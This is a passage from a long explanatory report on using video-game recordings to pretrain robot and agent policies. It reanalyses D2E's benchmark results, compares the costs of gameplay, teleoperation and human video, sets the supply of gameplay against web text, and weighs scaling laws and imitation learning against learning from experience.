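|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 97.0% | 93.6% | 54.2% | 84.8% |
| Human recordings | 95.8% | 98.4% | 98.6% | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| Human recordings and pseudo-labels | 89.6% | 98.2% | 93.8% | 87.2% | 92.2% |

The long tasks account for 83% of the gain from human recordings. On the other three sets, the average rose only from 95.0% to 97.6%. Adding the pseudo-labelled video lowered the average by 4.4 points, and the resulting model did worse on the layout tasks than the one trained without gameplay.

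The large gain on long tasks may depend on the short training schedule. The team used a tenth of the usual number of steps for LIBERO, and the model trained without gameplay made little progress for about the first thousand steps. It might have caught up with the full schedule. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the results vary between runs.

D2E reports in its abstract that its model matches or surpasses robot models up to seven times its size, such as OpenVLA, which scores 76.5%. But the version trained without gameplay already beats OpenVLA by eight points, so gameplay explains only part of the lead. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, scores 97.1%.

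Meta-World, a second simulated benchmark, has 50 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The team made ten attempts at each task:

| Difficulty | Attempts | No gameplay | Human recordings | Human recordings and pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 280 | 55.4% | 53.6% | 52.1% |
| Medium | 110 | 14.5% | 18.2% | 16.4% |
| Hard | 60 | 1.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Very hard | 50 | 8.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
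| Average of the four levels | | 19.9% | 25.0% | 24.8% |

Choi and colleagues report an improvement of about five percentage points, a relative gain of about a quarter. However, their average gives the five very hard tasks together as much weight as the 28 easy ones. If every attempt counts equally, the model trained without gameplay succeeded in 176 of 500 attempts, and the two trained with gameplay succeeded in 185 and 180. Even the larger difference, nine successes out of 500 attempts, could easily be luck.

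### A real arm and 30 attempts

The only test on physical hardware used the SO101, a small robot arm, which had to pick up a cube and put it in a box. After training on 208 demonstrations, both models previously trained on gameplay succeeded in 80% of their attempts, compared with 70% for the model without gameplay training.

The model trained on gameplay succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts, and the model trained without it succeeded in 21. If gameplay had no effect and the 45 successes fell at random among the 60 attempts, the gameplay model would still lead by three or more successes about 28% of the time. The result is compatible with an effect between a loss of about 12 percentage points and a gain of about 32. To reliably detect a real improvement from 70% to 80%, the team would have needed about 290 attempts per model.

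### Navigation, where the pattern reversed

In the CANVAS benchmark, a simulated robot has to find its way through five places, following instructions that are either precise or misleading. Here the human recordings made no difference overall, and the pseudo-labelled video helped:

| Place | Instructions | No gameplay | Human recordings | Human recordings and pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
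| Gallery | Misleading | 53.3% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Gallery | Precise | 100.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Office | Misleading | 100.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| Office | Precise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Orchard | Misleading | 53.3% | 53.3% | 86.7% |
| Orchard | Precise | 40.0% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| Street, on the road | Misleading | 94.4% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Street, on the road | Precise | 100.0% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
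| Street, on the pavement | Misleading | 40.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Street, on the pavement | Precise | 73.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| All attempts | | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |

The totals correspond to 113, 113 and 125 successes in 150 attempts each. Ten of the twelve extra successes came from trials with misleading instructions in the orchard and on the pavement, and each of those rows covers only 15 attempts. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the navigation result is stronger than the one from the real arm but still not conclusive.

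Choi and colleagues suggest that manipulation needs precise labels, while navigation depends more on high-level planning and so benefits from more, and more varied, gameplay. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the LIBERO results very well. Gameplay helped mainly on LIBERO's long tasks, which also require planning, and the pseudo-labels made results on those tasks worse. Each model was trained only once, so the reversal could also be partly chance.

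### Game data or just more training?

The model without gameplay started as InternVL3-1B and was trained directly on the robot demonstrations. The other two were trained on gameplay first, which changed every part of the network. Any improvement might therefore come from learning how images relate to key presses, from training on a lot of video, or from more training in sequence prediction.

The team could have separated these by training a fourth model on the same videos for the same number of steps, with the action labels shuffled between clips. If that model had done just as well on LIBERO, the players' inputs would not have been the cause. The team reports neither this control nor one with the same amount of training on non-game data.

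The results count against the simplest version of this objection. The model with pseudo-labels had the most training but did worse on LIBERO than the one with only human recordings, so extra training doesn't always help. The gain on LIBERO's long tasks, from 54.2% to 93.6%, is also too large to be explained by the limited number of attempts. Something in the gameplay stage made the model learn those tasks faster, but we can't tell from this experiment what it was.

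### Eight minutes with a walking robot

General Intuition, which trains on Medal's clips, claims to have adapted its game-playing model to a large four-legged robot with eight minutes of real-world data, according to i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI*. The data came from the street, but the robot then explored the company's office using a single camera, occasionally clipping a chair leg or a bin. The same model had been playing a game nearby for 100 hours without a break.

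Silicon Canals also reports that people were walking through the office and placing new objects in the robot's way. These conditions differed from the training footage, and eight minutes is very little data. If the account is accurate, the model learned something from games about avoiding obstacles that also works with a real camera.

But these accounts don't give a success rate, the number of trials or the length of the test. They also don't compare the robot with one trained on the same eight minutes without gameplay, so they can't show what the games contributed. The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) sets out the company's argument for gameplay but has no robot results.

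The task was also forgiving, because the robot was exploring without a destination and few turns could count as mistakes. A robot vacuum cleaner also wanders round a room and bumps into chair legs, though it usually has sensors other than a camera. The company's founder, Pim de Witte, says the model can run any machine that a person could steer with a gamepad or a mouse and keyboard, according to i-SCOOP. This suggests that the model chose a speed and direction, while the robot's own software moved its legs and kept it upright.

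The company doesn't seem to expect gameplay to be enough. It prefers customers who can supply real-world data, and i-SCOOP reports that workers on its paid platform, Nerve, can move from labelling data to operating robots remotely. In September 2026, Takahashi reported that the company was starting to make its models available, so others may soon be able to test the claim.

### What a key press leaves out

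When a player presses F to open a treasure chest, the chest opens automatically. A robot has to put its fingers under the lid, pull hard enough to lift it, and notice if its fingers slip. Game recordings contain none of this, because players don't choose how hard to grip and there is no touch data to record.

Friction is usually simpler in games too. A character can pick up a wet glass as easily as a dry one, unless the developers programmed a difference. A real gripper has to hold the wet glass more tightly without breaking it, and the right force depends on the glass's material, its weight and how full it is.

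A robot's gears also loosen and its motors heat up with use, so the same command can produce a slightly different movement from one week to the next. A policy trained only on games has never had to correct for this, because the W key moves a character at the same speed on the first day and the thousandth.

The largest gap between games and robots is probably the robot's body. In many first-person games, the player's body is little more than a moving camera, and a single key moves it forward. A robot arm has several joints that must move together, and different arms have different joints. In D2E's LIBERO experiments, the policy received the arm's state as an extra input alongside two camera images, and it had to learn what that input meant entirely from the robot demonstrations.

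Players also have little reason to avoid walls and other obstacles, since games usually don't penalize collisions. A model trained to copy them may not learn to avoid collisions either, which could injure people if it controls a heavy robot in a crowded office.

Gameplay is therefore more likely to teach a robot where to go and what to do next than how to handle an object. D2E's gains on long tasks and navigation fit this, but its tests are too small to establish it.

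### Recording a robot directly

The usual way to get the missing information is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that the robot's state and camera images form the training examples for behaviour cloning. These recordings match the robot exactly because it made the movements itself. But each operator needs a robot, the controls are clumsy, and often only part of the data is useful.

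Choi and colleagues compare their recordings with DROID, a robot dataset of similar size from 2024. DROID took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect, while D2E's 14 players took a month. The difference in labour was smaller than those durations suggest. The players recorded an average of 24 hours each, whereas DROID's collectors would have recorded only about seven. The collectors probably spent most of that year setting up robots, moving them and preparing scenes.

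Estimates of the cost vary widely:

- *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* puts a teleoperation station at $40,000 to $60,000. Y Combinator's *Sensei robotics training data at scale*, a start-up's pitch for a cheaper method, gives a similar figure of $40,000 or more.
- Essentials of EAI Research's *Data Collection for Embodied AI* estimates the cost of robot time at $10 to $100 an hour.
- Live in the Future's *It Costs $26.5 Million a Year to Train a Humanoid Robot's Brain* (2026) gives operators' pay as $30 an hour and the cost of each recorded action as $0.51 to $2.55.

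With $30 in wages added, robot time costs $40 to $130 an hour, or roughly $13,000 to $44,000 for 335 hours. At the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its Minecraft players, 335 hours of gameplay would cost $6,700. By this rough estimate, robot data costs two to six times as much as gameplay with exact inputs. That difference isn't large if a robot learns much more from an hour of robot data. The big savings come only from existing video, in which the inputs are missing or inferred.

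### Filming people's hands

Robotics companies also use recordings of people doing ordinary tasks with a camera on their head or sensors on their hands. *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot* describes NVIDIA's EgoScale, which trained a policy on 20,854 hours of human video, more than 60 times the size of D2E's human recordings. AirExo-2, a wearable rig that captures arm movements directly, costs about $600 in parts, roughly a hundredth of the price of a teleoperation station.

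The company Generalist took a similar route with its GEN-1 model, which learned from human activity recorded with wearable devices rather than from teleoperation alone, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Generalist acknowledges that the model does not perform every task reliably enough for production.

Ordinary head-mounted video lacks action labels, much as gameplay video does. It shows a hand closing round a cup but not the command that would make a robot do the same. EgoScale converts wrist and finger-joint motion into movements for a robot hand and uses these as action labels. A small set of matched human and robot recordings helps the model learn how the two correspond.

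Unlike gameplay, these videos show real hands handling real objects, so friction and weight affect what happens, but the forces aren't visible. Instrumental's *Three Ways to Train Humanoids, and Why None Solve Execution Yet* argues that such video therefore shows what a task looks like but not how to carry it out, whereas teleoperation can record force as well. However, Potter notes that teleoperators often can't feel the object they are moving, so a recording can include the force on the gripper even though the operator had to judge the grip by eye.

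### Demonstrations inside a simulator

A person can also steer a simulated robot. For example, the 2025 competition for BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator with 1,000 household activities, came with 10,000 demonstrations by human operators. They total about 1,200 hours and cover 50 of the activities. The operators' time costs money, but there is no robot to buy or repair.

These recordings look like gameplay but contain much more of what a robot needs. The action labels record the robot's joint movements instead of key presses, and the simulator can calculate the gripper's contact forces. The demonstrations also show useful chores, while D2E's players spent many of their hours on shooters. But someone has to build the simulator and pay for every hour of demonstrations, whereas people already make gameplay footage for their own reasons.

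Simulated contact still only approximates real contact. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) points out that real objects shift, lighting changes and physical interactions vary between attempts. World Labs, which develops AI models of 3D spaces, bought the simulation company SceniX in July 2026 to work on this problem. SceniX copies real robots and rooms into a simulator, varies them to train a policy, and then returns the policy to the real robot. This training is closer to the final task than any commercial game, but it has to start with real-world measurements, which gameplay was supposed to make less necessary.

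## How the supply of gameplay compares with web text

Language models owe much of their ability to the amount of text on the web. Whether gameplay could do the same for agents depends partly on how much of it exists. People measure text in tokens and gameplay in hours, so comparing the two amounts requires several assumptions, and the result can change several hundredfold depending on which ones are used.

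### How much text there is

Most open text collections come from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies part of the web roughly once a month and gives the copies away. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's copy has 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. About a third of the pages had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The extracted text takes up 5.84 TiB compressed. If compression shrinks text to a third of its size and a token takes four bytes, that is about 5 trillion tokens, before anyone removes duplicates and junk.

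FineWeb, which the company Hugging Face released in 2024, is a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 of these crawls. Its successor, FineWeb2, covers more than 1,000 other languages. DCLM-Pool, also from 2024, is largely unfiltered and has 240 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, including text written by other models, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, including images and video.

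In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate covers only text good enough to train on and allows for using the same text several times. They gave an 80% chance that developers would reach the limit between 2026 and 2032. Training sets of 40 trillion tokens would have to double about three more times to reach 300 trillion.

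The date when the stock of text runs out depends on how developers train their models. For a fixed amount of computing, a model performs best when trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Many developers go well past that ratio because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about ten times the recommended amount. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers typically used five times the recommended amount, but only until 2025 if they used a hundred times.

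These forecasts have changed a lot before. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. They later raised their estimate of the stock for two reasons that didn't require the web to grow: carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books and scientific papers, and models can be trained on the same text several times without much loss.

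### Hours of play converted to steps

The table below converts the sizes of the main gameplay collections to action tokens, using the rates of Open-P2P's policy, 20 steps a second and eight action tokens a step. Many of the recordings use other rates and formats. The table counts a year of play as 8,766 hours.

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) puts Microsoft's Bleeding Edge recordings at 8.6 years. It also gives a total of 1.63 billion frames at ten a second, which is only about 45,000 hours, or 5.2 years, so the figure in that row may be too high. The StarCraft II figure is certainly too high, because players give a few commands a second and the replays contain those commands but no video.

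| Recordings | Hours | Steps | Action tokens | Games | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II replays used for AlphaStar Unplugged | 263,000 | 19 billion | 150 billion | 1 | Game's own log |
| Bleeding Edge | 75,000 | 5.4 billion | 43 billion | 1 | Publisher's log |
| VPT's web videos | 70,000 | 5.0 billion | 40 billion | 1 | Inferred from video |
| NitroGen | 40,000 | 2.9 billion | 23 billion | Over 1,000 | Read from overlays |
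| Game-TARS | 20,000 | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | Over 500 | Recorded |
| PLAICraft | 10,000 | 0.7 billion | 5.8 billion | 1 | Platform's log |
| Reka's Counter-Strike 2 matches | 10,000 | 0.7 billion | 5.8 billion | 1 | Match files |
| Open-P2P | 8,300 | 0.6 billion | 4.8 billion | 44 | Recorded |
| GameHorizon Suite | 5,000 | 0.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 21 | Recorded |
| One year of Medal clips, at 30 seconds each | 25 million | 1.8 trillion | 14 trillion | Many | Unknown for most clips |

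Without Medal, the table adds up to about 500,000 hours, or 290 billion action tokens. That is about 2% of FineWeb.

Medal's 3 billion yearly clips would contain nearly as many action tokens as FineWeb has text tokens if they averaged 30 seconds and all came with the player's inputs. Medal has published neither the average length nor the share of clips with inputs. If the clips average 15 seconds and one in ten has inputs, the total falls to 0.7 trillion tokens.

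Unlabelled footage is also plentiful. VPT's team thought it could have collected over a million hours of Minecraft, or 72 billion steps. Labelling on that scale is possible, since si.inc has labelled 11 million hours of computer work.

Programs can also produce gameplay. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) used about 55 billion steps of NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, played by a rule-based program called AutoAscend. That is more than all the human recordings in the table combined, apart from Medal's clips, but it all comes from one program playing one game.

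### One hour of play can be 36,000 tokens or 25 million

Open-P2P's eight tokens a step cover only the actions. Once the picture counts as well, the total depends mainly on how finely a model cuts up each frame:

| Way of counting | Tokens in an hour of play |
|---|---|
| One input per step, ten steps a second (Pearce and colleagues' simpler policy) | 36,000 |
| 30 tokens per second of video (Villalobos and colleagues) | 108,000 |
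| Eight action tokens per step, 20 steps a second | 576,000 |
| 556 picture and action tokens per step, ten steps a second (Pearce and colleagues' more detailed policy) | 20 million |
| 350 tokens per frame, 20 frames a second (Liu and colleagues) | 25 million |

The first and fourth rows describe the same recordings of Bleeding Edge but count tokens differently. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, with every recording used four times, the recordings would be enough for a model with about 330 million parameters using the first row's count, or 180 billion using the fourth row's. A figure such as "a trillion tokens of gameplay" therefore means very little until the developer explains what a token is.

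Hours are a safer unit, but they don't predict how good an agent will be either. Liu and colleagues put the training hours of several agents next to their success rates on OpenHA, a set of Minecraft tasks with instructions:

| Agent | Hours of gameplay in training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 | 3.5% |
| JARVIS-VLA | About 192 | 24.5% |
| Game-TARS, larger version | About 22,000 | 64.5% |
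| Liu and colleagues' policy, trained on scripted play | 150 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | None listed | 82.7% |

This comparison puts VPT at a disadvantage because it can't follow instructions, while the agents listed below it all began as models trained on text and images. Google hasn't said how much gameplay Gemini trained on, if any. Even so, the agent with the most hours came last, and the differences in hours are far too large to be rounding errors. Liu and colleagues note that their hour figures are partly conversions from frames and tokens, and they warn against treating them as a controlled test of data efficiency.

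### How much a key press tells a model

A player who holds W for one second produces 20 steps but makes perhaps one decision. The frames also barely differ, because they are only 50 milliseconds apart. In Game-TARS's recordings, more than 90% of actions repeat the previous one.

Information theory offers a way to discount the repeats. If a model gives an event probability p, the event carries −log₂ p bits of information for that model, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and an event the model was certain of carries none. If the model's perplexity is P, each event carries log₂ P bits on average.

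Open-P2P's largest policy reaches a keyboard perplexity of about 1.13, so each prediction carries

log₂ 1.13 ≈ 0.18 bits

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that gives DeepMind's Chinchilla model a loss on text of about 1.94 nats (2.8 bits) per token. Newer models predict text better, but the formula puts the lowest possible loss at 2.4 bits per token. A text token therefore carries roughly 16 times as much information as one keyboard prediction.

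Each step of Open-P2P has four keyboard tokens. If the perplexity is an average over those tokens, a step carries about 0.7 bits and a second of play carries about 14 bits. The 600 million steps would then hold as much keyboard information as 150 million tokens of text, and FineWeb is 100,000 times as large. If the perplexity instead describes all four tokens together, the ratio is four times as high. This calculation leaves out the mouse, which could add a lot of information in shooters, where aiming matters a great deal.

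At 250 words a minute and 0.8 words a token, a reader gets through about five tokens, or 14.5 bits, a second. By this rough measure, an hour of play at the keyboard contains about as much information as an hour of reading matter. But people have kept far more text than gameplay. The estimated total stock of 300 trillion tokens would take 16 billion hours to read, while the collections above contain half a million hours of play.

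People play enough to supply the 16 billion hours, but recordings that include the players' inputs are scarce. If each of Medal's 17 million monthly players played for an hour a day, they would produce about 6 billion hours a year, and three years of complete logs would exceed 16 billion hours.

Bits are also an imperfect measure, because they measure how unpredictable data is rather than how useful it is. A recording of dice rolls contains many bits, but a model can learn nothing useful from them. A player's nervous tapping is also hard to predict, and copying it would be pointless. Conversely, the few steps where a player releases a key to avoid a cliff might add almost no bits to the total, but they are the ones an agent most needs to get right.

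### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that text provides little data compared with vision. In his 2024 version of the argument, a language model trains on 10^13 tokens of about two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 170,000 years to read that much text.

A four-year-old child, by contrast, has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumes that the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

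16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

This is more than 50 times as much data as the language model had. People upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube in about half an hour, so footage on this scale is plentiful. LeCun concludes that AI systems won't reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

The factor of 50 depends heavily on the assumed data rate of the optic nerves. In talks in 2025, LeCun used 2 megabytes a second instead of 20, and put the text at about 10^14 bytes to reflect larger training sets. With those figures, the child takes in roughly as much data in only four years as the text contains.

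The usual objection is that most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment before. The Bleeding Edge recordings give a rough idea of how much this matters. They take up 27.89 TiB for 8.6 years of play at 60 frames a second, or about 113 kilobytes per second of play. At that rate, the child's 16,000 hours would fit into 6.5 terabytes. Text can be compressed too. At 2.8 bits a token, LeCun's 10^13 tokens would take 3.5 terabytes, which reduces the ratio of the child's visual data to text from 50 to about two.

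That comparison suggests that most of the original gap came from counting the same information many times. It isn't exact, because game graphics are simpler than a real kitchen or playground, video compression discards some detail, and the retina has already compressed what the eye takes in.

LeCun responds that redundancy makes learning without labels possible. Perfectly compressed data look like random noise, and a model can't learn to predict noise. A video of a falling ball is redundant because each frame can be predicted from the earlier ones, and a model that learns to make that prediction has learned something about how objects fall.

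Both arguments have merit, and which one matters depends on what the model has to predict. In Pearce and colleagues' more detailed set-up, each step consists of 540 picture tokens and 16 action tokens. A world model learns from its errors on the picture tokens, which make up 97% of the total, while a policy trained by behaviour cloning learns only from its errors on the other 3%. LeCun's argument is therefore a good reason to train world models on gameplay video, but it gives little support to cloning by itself. Dreamer 4's results also support training world models this way, since cloning worked much better on top of a world model trained on the same recordings.

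### Labels, subjects and reasons

Text needs no separate labels, whereas unlabelled gameplay videos greatly outnumber curated demonstrations, as Yue and colleagues note. Text also covers far more subjects. The August crawl draws on 33.1 million domains, which cover medicine, law, plumbing and most other things people do. NitroGen has the widest range of games in the table, but only 91 of them have more than 100 hours each. Action role-playing games, platformers and action-adventures make up 62.5% of its hours, and these give an agent many examples of skills such as jumping but very few of tasks such as filling in a form.

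More hours of other gameplay can't always make up for a skill missing from the training data. Liu and colleagues trained policies on different mixtures of scripted combat, obstacle courses and dodging, then tested them on games they hadn't trained on. Policies trained without combat scored zero in a shooting game. In a survival game, a policy trained only on dodging scored 0.744. Adding obstacle courses lowered the score to 0.427, because the policy kept running forward and fell off. Adding combat instead raised it to 0.812.

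Research on robots supports the same conclusion. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compares two ways of enlarging a collection of first-person video, adding only hours and adding hours with new tasks and scenes. Robot success rose faster with the added variety, and the advantage was more than twice as large in unfamiliar scenes as in the standard test.

People often explain their actions in writing. A forum post about a broken boiler may give the goal, the failed attempts and the reason the final fix worked. Gameplay recordings show the attempts but usually not the goal or the reasons. Only about a quarter of VPT's video hours had captions of the player talking, and Game-TARS had to ask its players to think aloud. Plenty of text leaves out the reasons too, but a model trained on trillions of tokens can learn from the pages that include them.

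### Storage, ownership and repeated use

The text a person reads in an hour takes up about 75 kilobytes. An hour of recorded Bleeding Edge gameplay takes up about 400 megabytes, over 5,000 times as much. At 400 megabytes an hour, one year's worth of Medal clips would take up 10 petabytes, compared with 1.2 petabytes for the entire estimated stock of public text. Shrinking the frames saves a lot of space, and Open-P2P's policy works with frames of 192 by 192 pixels, but small text and distant enemies may no longer be visible at that size.

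Anyone can download Common Crawl, and no single website owner can remove much of it. Input logs belong to the company that recorded them. Microsoft's researchers could use data from Bleeding Edge because they had an agreement with its developer. Villalobos and colleagues left private messages out of their text estimate because using them raises legal problems and they are spread over platforms with competing interests. Most input logs have the same two problems. The public collections, such as NitroGen, Open-P2P and Reka's matches, are much smaller than what the platforms could assemble.

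Developers can extend either supply by training on the same data more than once. For text, up to four passes work nearly as well as new data. Pearce and colleagues took this limit from research on language models and applied it to gameplay without testing it separately.

Evidence from games on repeating training data is mixed. VPT trained its policy for 30 passes over its videos, and the longer the policy had trained, the better it played after fine-tuning. When Yue and colleagues trained a policy on a tenth of their labelled data, it began to overfit after around 30 passes. Neither result shows how much training on a repeated hour of gameplay helps compared with a new one.

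### Scaling laws for imitation

Two studies from before 2025 tested whether imitation learning improves with scale as predictably as language modelling does. Their models were tiny by today's standards, but the studies are still the most careful comparisons with text.

Tuyls and colleagues trained networks to imitate expert programs in eight Atari games and NetHack. In every game, the loss fell smoothly and the score rose as they used more computing power. In most of the Atari games, the networks came to play as well as the experts.

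NetHack was harder. The best agent trained to imitate the program AutoAscend scored 7,784 points with one type of character, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier agent trained only on recordings. AutoAscend itself averaged about 17,000, and the fitted curve levels off well below that. One likely reason is that AutoAscend stores much more of the game's history than the imitating agent could. The agent's predictions kept improving until it had access to 4,096 steps of history.

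Scaling studies also ask how to divide extra computing power between a larger model and more data. If C is the amount of computing, N the best number of parameters and D the best amount of data, then

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b, with a + b ≈ 1

Suppose a developer has 100 times as much computing power. With a = 0.5, both the model and the gameplay data should grow tenfold. With a = 0.66, the model should grow 21-fold and the data less than fivefold. With a = 0.32, the model should grow less than fivefold and the data about 23-fold.

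Researchers can estimate a by finding the best model at each level of computing, or by fitting a formula to all the training runs. These are the values of a from both methods, with Hoffmann and colleagues' results for text at the top:

| Task | From the best models | From a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Text (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Text, one character per token (Pearce and colleagues) | 0.66 | |
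| Text, ordinary tokens (Pearce and colleagues) | 0.44 | |
| NetHack, imitation (Tuyls and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Bleeding Edge, world model, 256 tokens per frame | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Bleeding Edge, world model, 540 tokens per frame | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Bleeding Edge, imitation, 540 tokens per frame | | 0.32 |
| Bleeding Edge, imitation, one input per frame | 0.66 | 0.47 |

### Which of these can be compared with text

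The world model with 256 tokens per frame is the closest match to a language model. Both predict nearly every token in their sequences, and the same method produced the values of 0.49 for the world model and 0.50 for text. Pearce and colleagues also tested the prediction by training a model with 894 million parameters on ten times as much compute, and the result was close to what they had predicted.

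Even this match may be partly coincidental. Splitting the same frames into 540 tokens raised the exponent to 0.62, and splitting text into single characters had a similar effect, so there is no single exponent for text to compare with gameplay's.

For imitation, Pearce and colleagues describe the exponent as rising from 0.32 to 0.66 when the policy receives each frame as one input instead of 540 tokens, but the two numbers come from different methods. Using the formula for both, the exponent rises from 0.32 to 0.47, less than half the reported increase.

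A plausible explanation for the low value of 0.32 is that the policy gets feedback on only 3% of its tokens, and the feedback is vague, since a player may push the stick forward to chase an enemy, escape one or reach a checkpoint. To test this, the team trained small models on Shakespeare. The exponent was 0.63 when a model had to predict every character. It fell to 0.15 when the model was scored only on the last of 16 characters, and only on which of two random groups that character belonged to. Reducing the feedback on text lowered the exponent about as much as going from the world model (0.78) to the policy with 540 tokens per frame (0.32).

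NetHack's exponent of 0.61 comes from a method that Hoffmann and colleagues also used, so the comparison with text is fair in that respect. But its 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.71, and the player was a program, which played much more consistently than humans do. Tuyls and colleagues also calculated exponents for the game score, which have no equivalent in text.

Open-P2P's 2026 scaling law describes how loss falls with more data for a model of fixed size, so its exponent of 0.23 doesn't belong in the table. The corresponding exponent for text is similar, at about 0.28, but the comparison is imperfect because Open-P2P's policy was trained on the same data many times, while Hoffmann and colleagues' models were trained mostly on unrepeated text.

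All of these laws concern the loss, and a lower loss is useful only if the agent also plays better. Pearce and colleagues reanalysed results from Atari and NetHack and found correlations stronger than −0.94 between loss and score. They argue that the link is weak in other studies because those models trained repeatedly on small datasets. This could explain why Player2's extra video lowered the loss without making its agent noticeably better, though the video also came from a different mix of games.

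More recent work has tested the link on physical robots. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that loss fell almost exactly linearly with the logarithm of training hours as first-person human video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The robot's average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71, or about nine points per doubling. *HumanScale* (2026) fits the same kind of curve, though less closely for familiar tasks than for new ones. Nobody has published a comparable curve relating hours of gameplay to a robot's success rate, so it is still unknown how much an hour of gameplay helps compared with an hour of human video.

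## Arguments for and against relying on imitation

An imitating policy predicts players' actions better when it is trained on more recordings, but the people who build agents disagree about how capable imitation can make them. Pim de Witte of General Intuition is relying on recorded play. David Silver and Richard Sutton, both prominent reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver has left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based on this idea.

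### Why developers copy players

De Witte argues that language models are strong at text but weak at space, time, motion and causality, according to AInauten's *Why this CEO thinks video games make better training data*. In a Naavik podcast interview, he recommends games because they offer a consistent first-person view and, if the platform records them, action labels. RoboPapers' *Ep#42*, another interview with the company, adds that games are extremely diverse and the captured data has no annotation errors.

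Medal's labels may be free of errors, but going by Medal's description, they leave out how far the mouse moved. According to Latent Space, De Witte sees world models and language models as complementary, and he doesn't present gameplay as a replacement for text.

A more general argument for imitation is that it needs no reward. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that a behaviour is often simple to demonstrate but hard to design a reward for. For instance, it is easy to record a good teammate in a shooter covering the others without getting in their way, but difficult to write a formula that rewards this.

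Someone still has to decide which gameplay to copy. AlphaStar's developers picked games won by top players, and VPT's developers picked the first five minutes of new Minecraft worlds. Like a reward, these choices helped determine what behavior the agents learned.

Imitation also doesn't require running the game during training. Reinforcement learning at VPT's scale is practical only for a developer who can run thousands of copies of the game at once. Behaviour cloning needs only the recordings, although the developer still needs the game to test whether the agent plays well.

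The evidence most strongly supports using imitation to begin exploring, since neither AlphaStar nor VPT's agent got far without it. Silver helped develop AlphaStar, so both sides accept this.

Imitation also produces human-like behaviour, including mistakes. Web Directions' *World Models & General Intuition* describes a demonstration in which an agent trained purely by imitation made human-like errors. Such errors may be welcome in a computer-controlled teammate, the kind of character Player2 wants to sell, but they have no benefit in a robot carrying dishes.

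The evidence that imitation will scale as text pretraining did is weaker. Loss falls smoothly with more data, but Player2's extra video lowered the loss without making the agent noticeably better.

### Can a copy play better than the players?

A policy that copies how often players choose each action also makes mistakes as often as they do. Suppose each player dodges 80% of attacks and freezes in the other 20%, but different players freeze at different moments. A policy that samples actions with the same probabilities will also freeze in 20% of attacks, while one that always takes the most likely action will never freeze, and so will do better than any of the players it learned from.

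An agent can outplay the players it imitates when their mistakes are scattered, but this is much less likely when most of them make the same mistake. Always taking the most likely action is also risky, because in many situations the most common action is to do nothing.

Web Directions credits General Intuition's agents with some superhuman abilities. Copying highlights could explain this, since a policy trained on the best moments of millions of people should play better than a typical person. However, its training examples would still include only things that people had already done.

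### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they doubt that it can go much further in important fields such as mathematics and science. They argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong agent, and that records of existing knowledge by definition don't contain new theorems and technologies.

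They illustrate the second reason with a thought experiment. An agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have used spirits to explain a physical problem, and one that learned from people 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by testing their ideas against the world, which an agent that only imitates never does.

Silver and Sutton therefore want agents to keep learning over months or years from a stream of their own actions and observations. They want the reward to come from measurable results instead of a person's opinion of the action. For example, if a user asks to get fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the mixture when the user is dissatisfied.

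The argument that training data is running out applies poorly to gameplay, because most play has never been recorded together with the player's inputs. The argument that imitation cannot produce new discoveries applies fully, but it matters less for a robot that only has to load a dishwasher as well as a person does.

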